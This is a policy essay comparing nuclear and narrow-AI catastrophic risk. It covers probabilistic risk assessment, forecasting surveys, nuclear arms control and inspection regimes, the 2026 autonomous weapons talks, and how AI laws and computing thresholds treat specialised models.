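Probabilistic risk assessment requires a fairly complete list of possible faults. Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can make such a list for the most advanced AI. They contrast AI with medicine, where doctors may not know how often a new drug damages the liver but know what liver damage looks like, whereas AI analysts may fail to imagine a harm whose probability they should estimate.

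Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for imaginary terrorist attacks. The proposal would lengthen the list of known dangers, but they accept that it could not remove the deeper uncertainty.

The problem is smaller for narrow AI. A target-recognition model can miss an object, label it wrongly or report something that isn't there. Engineers could put each error at the start of an event tree and ask whether an operator would notice, whether another sensor would give a different reading and whether the weapon could still be stopped.

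Estimating reliable probabilities for the tree would be much harder. A pump of a given type fails at roughly the same rate in similar plants, whereas a learned model's error rate can change sharply with conditions, and an enemy can look for those in which it fails. Reactor designs change slowly, but a developer may retrain a model every month, and good results for the old version don't prove that the new one is equally safe.

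Risk assessment is therefore more useful for finding weak points around a narrow model than for calculating the probability of a disaster. Similarly, Sandia's engineers could not list every way a bomb might crash or burn, so they limited what a damaged weapon could do. A hard limit on a trading program's losses works the same way because it applies whatever caused the program's mistake.

### What years without a catastrophe can tell us

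A simple statistical rule shows how little we can conclude from the absence of nuclear war since 1945 and of any global catastrophe caused by AI.

If an event has the same probability r every year, and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding it for n years is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ʳⁿ

If an event occurs at random at a constant average rate of r per year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(-rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. After n years without the event, a rate above roughly 3/n would therefore make the record surprising. Statisticians call 3/n the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, and they call this approximation the "rule of three".

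For nuclear war, 81 years without one give 3/81, or about 3.7 percent a year. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, began to spread widely in 2012, and 14 years without an AI-caused global catastrophe give 3/14, or about 21 percent a year. (The approximation is a little high for such a short record. The exact figure is 19 percent.)

| Assumed probability each year | Chance of 81 years without the event | Chance of 14 years without it |
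|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 44% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 59% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 23% |
| 20% | Almost 0% | 4% |

Both records are what one would expect even if the true probability were close to zero, so neither limit is an estimate of the risk. The limit for AI is higher only because its record is shorter, so the comparison is not evidence that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

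The rule also assumes that the danger stays constant, but it has changed over time. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, and arsenals have since grown and shrunk enormously. A year with a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 is much more dangerous than an ordinary year, so the limit for an average year could be far too low for it.

This matters even more for AI. In 2012 deep learning was mostly used to classify photographs and recognise speech, and armies did not use it to select targets across a major air campaign. As an illustration, if exposure to dangerous uses had doubled every year, the 14 years would contain only about as much exposure as two years at today's level. The limit would then be 3/2, or 1.5 catastrophes a year, which rules out almost nothing.

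The same rule explains why Sandia could not rely on experience. Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion are compatible with a chance of up to about 9 percent per accident. The United States would have needed about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion to show in this way that the chance was below one in a million. The record is even weaker evidence than 32 full tests would be, because some of those weapons had no nuclear core.

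### What experts and forecasters expect

The best-known attempt to compare nuclear and AI risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions, and most of the rest were specialists in particular risks. Participants exchanged arguments and could revise their answers. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

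In 2024 the institute published another study, in which 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. A survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023 included questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

Saeri and colleagues published the newest large survey in June 2026. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw one another's answers and reasons.

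| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of people | 2100 | 4% |
| 2022 tournament | Nuclear experts | Same | 2100 | 8% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Same | 2100 | 12% |
| 2023 survey | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
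| 2024 nuclear study | Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | 2045 | 1% |
| 2024 nuclear study | Nuclear experts | Same | 2045 | 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk experts | Catastrophe from AI-aided weapons or cyberattacks | September 2030 | 21% |

All the figures are medians except the last, which is a mean, so a few very high answers could have raised it. It is also the least comparable with the others, because a loss of over $100 billion could count as a catastrophe even if few people died. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already caused more damage than that each year.

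The experts also answered only about risks they said they knew well, and people who say they know a risk well may be more worried about it than others. In the two of four recruitment channels where the researchers could track responses, only 20 percent of those invited took part. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell from 21 to 12 percent, but the survey did not specify the precautions, so respondents may have imagined very different ones.

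Whether AI or nuclear weapons ranks as the greater risk can depend on the death toll being forecast. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but they put the chance of human extinction at 0.38 percent from AI and 0.074 percent from nuclear weapons. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as roughly 3 percent, but that was the AI experts' median, not the superforecasters'.

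A good record on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on these. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Nuclear experts may have erred in the other direction. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29 percent on average. No attack took place, although that alone doesn't prove the estimate was too high.

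The 2024 nuclear experts' estimate of 5 percent equals about 0.24 percent a year if the risk is constant. By the rule of three, 81 years without a nuclear war gives an upper limit of 3.7 percent a year. The experts' figure is far below that limit, so the record cannot show whether they or the superforecasters were right.

None of these surveys gives a separate probability for narrow AI, and there is no established estimate elsewhere. The extinction questions mostly concern fears of much more general systems. The weapons category in the 2026 survey ranges from states' autonomous weapons to individuals' misuse of widely available tools, including general-purpose models. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 21 percent as the risk from narrow AI, or to scale it down by a guessed fraction.

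### Counting AI-triggered nuclear war once

Forecasts of nuclear war normally include every cause, while forecasts of AI catastrophe may include a nuclear war that AI helped to start. Adding the two forecasts would then count that war twice. Suppose a forecaster gives nuclear catastrophe a 5 percent chance and AI catastrophe a 4 percent chance, and that 1 percentage point of each is the same AI-triggered nuclear war. If the two catastrophes never occur together in any other way, the chance of at least one is 8 percent rather than 9.

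The 2026 survey has this overlap because its weapons category explicitly includes nuclear weapons. Two of its categories also overlap with each other. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that AI help with a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so those two percentages should not be added together either.

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, treats military AI as a risk in its own right, but much of the danger she describes would come through nuclear escalation. A list of threats can reasonably include both military AI and nuclear war, but an estimate of total risk should count AI-triggered nuclear war under only one of them. Counting it under AI makes AI look more dangerous relative to nuclear weapons than counting it under nuclear war does.

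Even a total that counts each war once would not measure how much danger AI adds, because some wars in which AI played a part would have happened without it.

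## The rules for nuclear technology and for narrow AI

Governments regulated nuclear technology before they had a reliable estimate of the danger. Their rules covered things that inspectors could find and count, mainly uranium, plutonium, reactors and missiles. The rules that affect narrow AI are newer and more scattered, and most were written with other subjects in mind, such as product safety or general-purpose models.

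### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, proposed that the United Nations create an authority to own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would be able to inspect any country, and no government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and would not give up its veto. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

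Neither side was willing to make itself vulnerable first. A treaty on military AI could run into the same problem if it required states to open their software to inspection before they knew whether their rivals would do the same.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

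In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty doesn't fully explain the low number, since most governments had their own reasons not to build nuclear weapons. But it gave them a way to check that their neighbours had made the same choice.

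The promise to disarm has a much weaker record. Members review the treaty about every five years, and the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the American delegation insisted the document criticize Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

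### Inspections, export controls and reactor licences

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the treaty's inspections. Its basic method resembles a bank audit. For each plant, inspectors calculate

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 200 and ships 180. It should then hold 520. If inspectors measure only 518, the two-kilogram gap could come from theft, residue in the pipes or a measurement error. Seals and cameras help them work out which. This accounting is least reliable in plants that process many tonnes a year, where even a small percentage error is a lot of material.

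An audit also covers only what a government has declared. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that gives them more information and short-notice access to undeclared sites. Countries can refuse to sign it or shut inspectors out altogether. North Korea expelled them, and Iran suspended cooperation after it was attacked in June 2025.

Export controls cover nuclear equipment. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They keep common lists of equipment that they export only under certain conditions. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls do not stop every buyer,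 but they slow nuclear programmes and leave a trail of orders that intelligence agencies can follow.

Licensing deals with accidents rather than weapons. A reactor's owner must convince a regulator that the design and site are safe before the plant can start. In the United States, control-room operators also need licences, and the owner must report serious faults within hours and usually send a written analysis within 60 days.

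These precautions can also lead to deaths by causing delays. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a licensing dispute delays it by a year and coal fills the gap, the usual estimate of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power implies about 200 deaths. Slow approval of medical AI can also cause deaths, and these won't appear in any accident report.

### The end of US-Russian limits

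New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and in some inspections the inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

The treaty expired in February 2026. In a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Kimball called it the last treaty capping the two largest arsenals. He warned that both countries could now expand their arsenals for the first time in decades. The treaty lapsed because relations between the two governments had collapsed, even though its counting rules were workable. This suggests that even a perfect method of inspecting software would not be enough to keep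 an AI treaty in force.

### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so a commander may not use one to attack civilians, but no treaty deals with these weapons specifically. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states that already bans blinding lasers, is the obvious place to write such a treaty. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating rules.

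Around 100 countries wanted to reach a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, notes that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating, and it names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the group's leaders.

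The supporters mainly argued that the existing laws of war were written without automated targeting decisions in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was sufficient and raised procedural objections that disrupted the meeting from its first day.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has the most developed proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others, with limits on their targets, duration, area and scale of use. A limit on scale would be directly relevant to the danger of mass casualties.

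The convention makes decisions by consensus, so one country can block them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the supporters made concessions over the last two days of the conference.

| Stage | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly restates existing law |
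| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an "instrument" that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

A group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, again by consensus. States will decide whether it should be binding only after the group has finished. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, which is accurate, but nobody has committed to adopting them.

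The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Supporters could write a treaty among themselves, outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records a large majority at the UN General Assembly that autumn, so they have enough support for at least a general statement. Governments banned anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The landmine ban still made the weapon less respectable and greatly reduced the trade in it, but Poland, Finland and the three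 Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack. An autonomous weapons treaty would probably come under the same strain, since countries would most want the weapons when they felt threatened.

### Pledges of human control over nuclear launch

The American and Chinese presidents' statement of November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made a broader pledge to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which on a natural reading includes assessing a warning. Both pledges appear in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

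In the resolution, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of these systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The remaining nuclear-weapon states abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore institute. Britain and France opposed a text that cited their own promise, presumably because they did not want the Assembly to supervise it.

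The United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The American delegation said the 2025 text risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology".

Attempts to address AI through the two nuclear treaties have not got much further. An early draft at the 2026 NPT conference referred to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final draft said only that discussions of emerging technologies should continue, according to South Asia Monitor's *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe*. On 4 December, members of the newer treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear states had boycotted the meeting, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN conference warns nuclear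 nations against AI use*.

The United States also has a law on this, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence act for 2025. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, or the checks that confirm an order is genuine. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) notes that this matches the agreement with China. The section also encourages the considered use of AI in early-warning networks, and it sets no penalty and requires no audit.

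The law allows many uses of AI elsewhere in the process. Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they helped it interpret large streams of data. This use is compatible with the statute and with the pledge to China.

Congress returned to the subject in the following year's defence act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. Many are meant to speed up the adoption of AI, while others require the Pentagon to write standards or set up a committee of senior officials to make policy on future systems.

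Other countries can verify very little of this. They can read a published policy, and under a future treaty they might visit a missile base and see that a crew was on duty. Neither would show whether leaders and crews relied on software in deciding that an attack had begun. The UN resolution calls only for governments to report voluntarily on their own measures.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly an unverified promise can fail. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after joining. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is more likely to hold because leaders want to keep that decision for themselves. However, the Soviet Perimeter system suggests that fear of a surprise attack could weaken such a promise.

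### How AI laws treat specialised models

The EU's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, regulates a list of high-risk uses, such as safety equipment in electricity networks, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. A narrow system of any size can fall under the rules for high-risk uses, but not under those for general-purpose models, which by definition show "significant generality" and handle a wide range of tasks.

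The act also excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models made solely for scientific research. The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law covers only models that learn from broad data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar.

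| System | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Army target-recognition model | Excluded (military) | Not covered |
| Protein-design model made solely for research | Excluded (research) | Not covered |
| AI that protects a power grid from faults | High-risk use; duties postponed | Not covered |
| AI that reads medical scans | Usually high-risk; duties postponed | Not covered |
| Trading algorithm | Not on the high-risk list | Not covered |
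| Very large language model | General-purpose rules apply | Covered |

Older laws fill some of these gaps. European financial rules require firms to test their trading algorithms and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Medical regulators approve software that diagnoses disease. But biological design tools have no comparable regulator, and a company could publish a tool that specialists considered dangerous without breaking any frontier AI law.

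### Computing thresholds

Lawmakers need a simple way to identify the most capable models before anyone has tested them. Many have chosen the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because developers know it in advance and more computing tends to produce a more capable model.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government if training a model took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a specialised model can become very good at biology with far less computing than a model that also has to learn to write essays and computer code.

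| Rule | Models covered | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | All | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 |
| 2023 US order | Mainly biological sequences | 10²³ | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" rules | General-purpose | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California | General-purpose | 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York | General-purpose | 10²⁶ | Due January 2027 |

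A common rule of thumb puts the training operations at six times the number of adjustable values in the model, multiplied by the number of pieces of data it reads. The genome model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA has about 40 billion adjustable values, which gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

That is more than 20 times the 2023 order's biological threshold, but only about a fiftieth of its general threshold and about a fifth of the European one, which would not apply to a narrow model anyway. When President Trump revoked the order, he ended its requirement that American developers report such models, and neither the European law nor California's replaces that requirement.

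The lower threshold would have applied well beyond large companies. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²³ operations would take about 69,000 chip-hours and cost about $140,000, which a university research group could pay from a grant. Training one with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. But under the order, developers had to file reports and did not need permission, so the main burden on a university would have been paperwork.

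A computing threshold is still a crude measure of danger. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, one of the most important models in biology, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which is far below even the lower threshold. A large model of crop genomes could exceed that threshold and be harmless. Developers also find ways to get the same performance from less computing, so over time more capable models will fall below any fixed threshold. A threshold works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

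### Which nuclear practices transfer

Licensing does not depend on controlling a scarce material. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, nearly all of them narrow. Developers keep retraining their models, and the agency has partly addressed this by letting manufacturers describe in advance what they intend to change and how they will test the result. If the agency agrees, they can make those changes without applying again. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons similarly required senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use. However, an army that licenses its own weapons has a conflict of interest, which reactor regulators are supposed to avoid by being independent.

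Incident reporting should transfer well too. In nuclear power, it is valuable because plants report small faults, so when one plant reports a faulty valve, others can fix the same valve before it fails. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will require companies to report serious incidents, but mainly after someone has been harmed or an essential service has failed. Engineers would learn more from near misses. Armed forces, which the rules don't cover, probably have many of these. The forces of one government could at least share reports with one another without publishing them.

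Reviews like those Williams proposes for nuclear forces have a precedent. In the early 1990s a panel chaired by the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick examined how American weapons might be used without authorization and recommended coded locks for missile submarines, which the navy later installed. Congress ordered another review in 2021. In her article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Williams argues that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. If so, a gap of 30 years is much too long. Any major change to software that helps officers interpret a warning would be a sensible reason for a new review.

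Crisis hotlines need no inspections. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to deliver and decode, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct link. Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that states also agree in advance how to handle incidents between autonomous systems, following the model of a 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid collisions. A government could then quickly tell a rival that a drone had malfunctioned, but this would help only if the rival believed it.

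Communication can also fail for ordinary reasons. Norway told Russia about a scientific rocket launch in January 1995, but the message never reached the radar crews, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Hotlines are still worth having because they are cheap, but they would be of little use in an exchange between machines that lasted only seconds.

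Inspections that count material would work poorly for AI, because copying a model leaves nothing missing for an audit to find. Governments can still count physical things, so a treaty could limit how many armed drones a country keeps near a border, or set a minimum distance from missile launchers of the kind Geist and Lohn suggested. The General Assembly's resolution also mentions using AI to help verify nuclear disarmament. Inspectors could look for an undeclared plant with the same kind of image recognition that helps an attacker look for missile trucks.

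In January 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export certain software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite images, except to Canada. It was a rare export control aimed at a specific kind of narrow AI, one with an obvious connection to nuclear forces. Officials defined the software by a particular combination of features, including a graphical interface for marking objects, to avoid restricting ordinary image recognition. A foreign engineer could get much of the same ability from free software. Controls on specialised sensors are easier to enforce because customs officers can find sensors in a shipment.

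### Regulating uses or regulating models

Rules about uses, such as requirements for a second sensor on an aircraft or a market-wide trading pause, apply regardless of what software a system runs. Regulators of aviation, medicine and finance also know their own fields. Rules at physical bottlenecks, such as requirements to screen DNA orders, also work after a model has become public.

These rules burden people who have done nothing wrong. Screening delays some legitimate orders and makes synthetic DNA more expensive for researchers, and hospitals may wait for a useful diagnostic tool while its maker gathers evidence. How much the rules hinder defence depends heavily on the weapon. Requiring a person to approve each target is a modest burden when officers choose the next day's bombing targets, but it could make a ship's gun useless against a missile that arrives in seconds. The Red Cross proposal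 deals with this by treating weapons that attack people differently from those that attack objects.

Rules on use also depend on someone being able to enforce them. A state that makes its own synthetic DNA or sends its own drones into battle does not need a supplier's permission.

The main argument for regulating models is that nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes it. A rule that applied before release could also prevent many kinds of misuse without regulators having to foresee each one.

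For most narrow AI, though, a rule on models that was meant to reach armies would instead burden farms and hospitals, since laws like the EU's exempt defence. The rule could be especially counterproductive in medicine, because the models that help design vaccines are among those that cause concern. Academic researchers, who have no legal departments, would also find it harder to comply than companies would.

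Biological design tools are the best candidates for an exception because their potential harm is large and specialists have already identified the tools that worry them most. A law could require an assessment before release for that small group, using a computing threshold only to help identify them, and leave other biological software alone. But it would come too late for tools that are already open source, and protection against their misuse would still depend largely on the companies that sell DNA.
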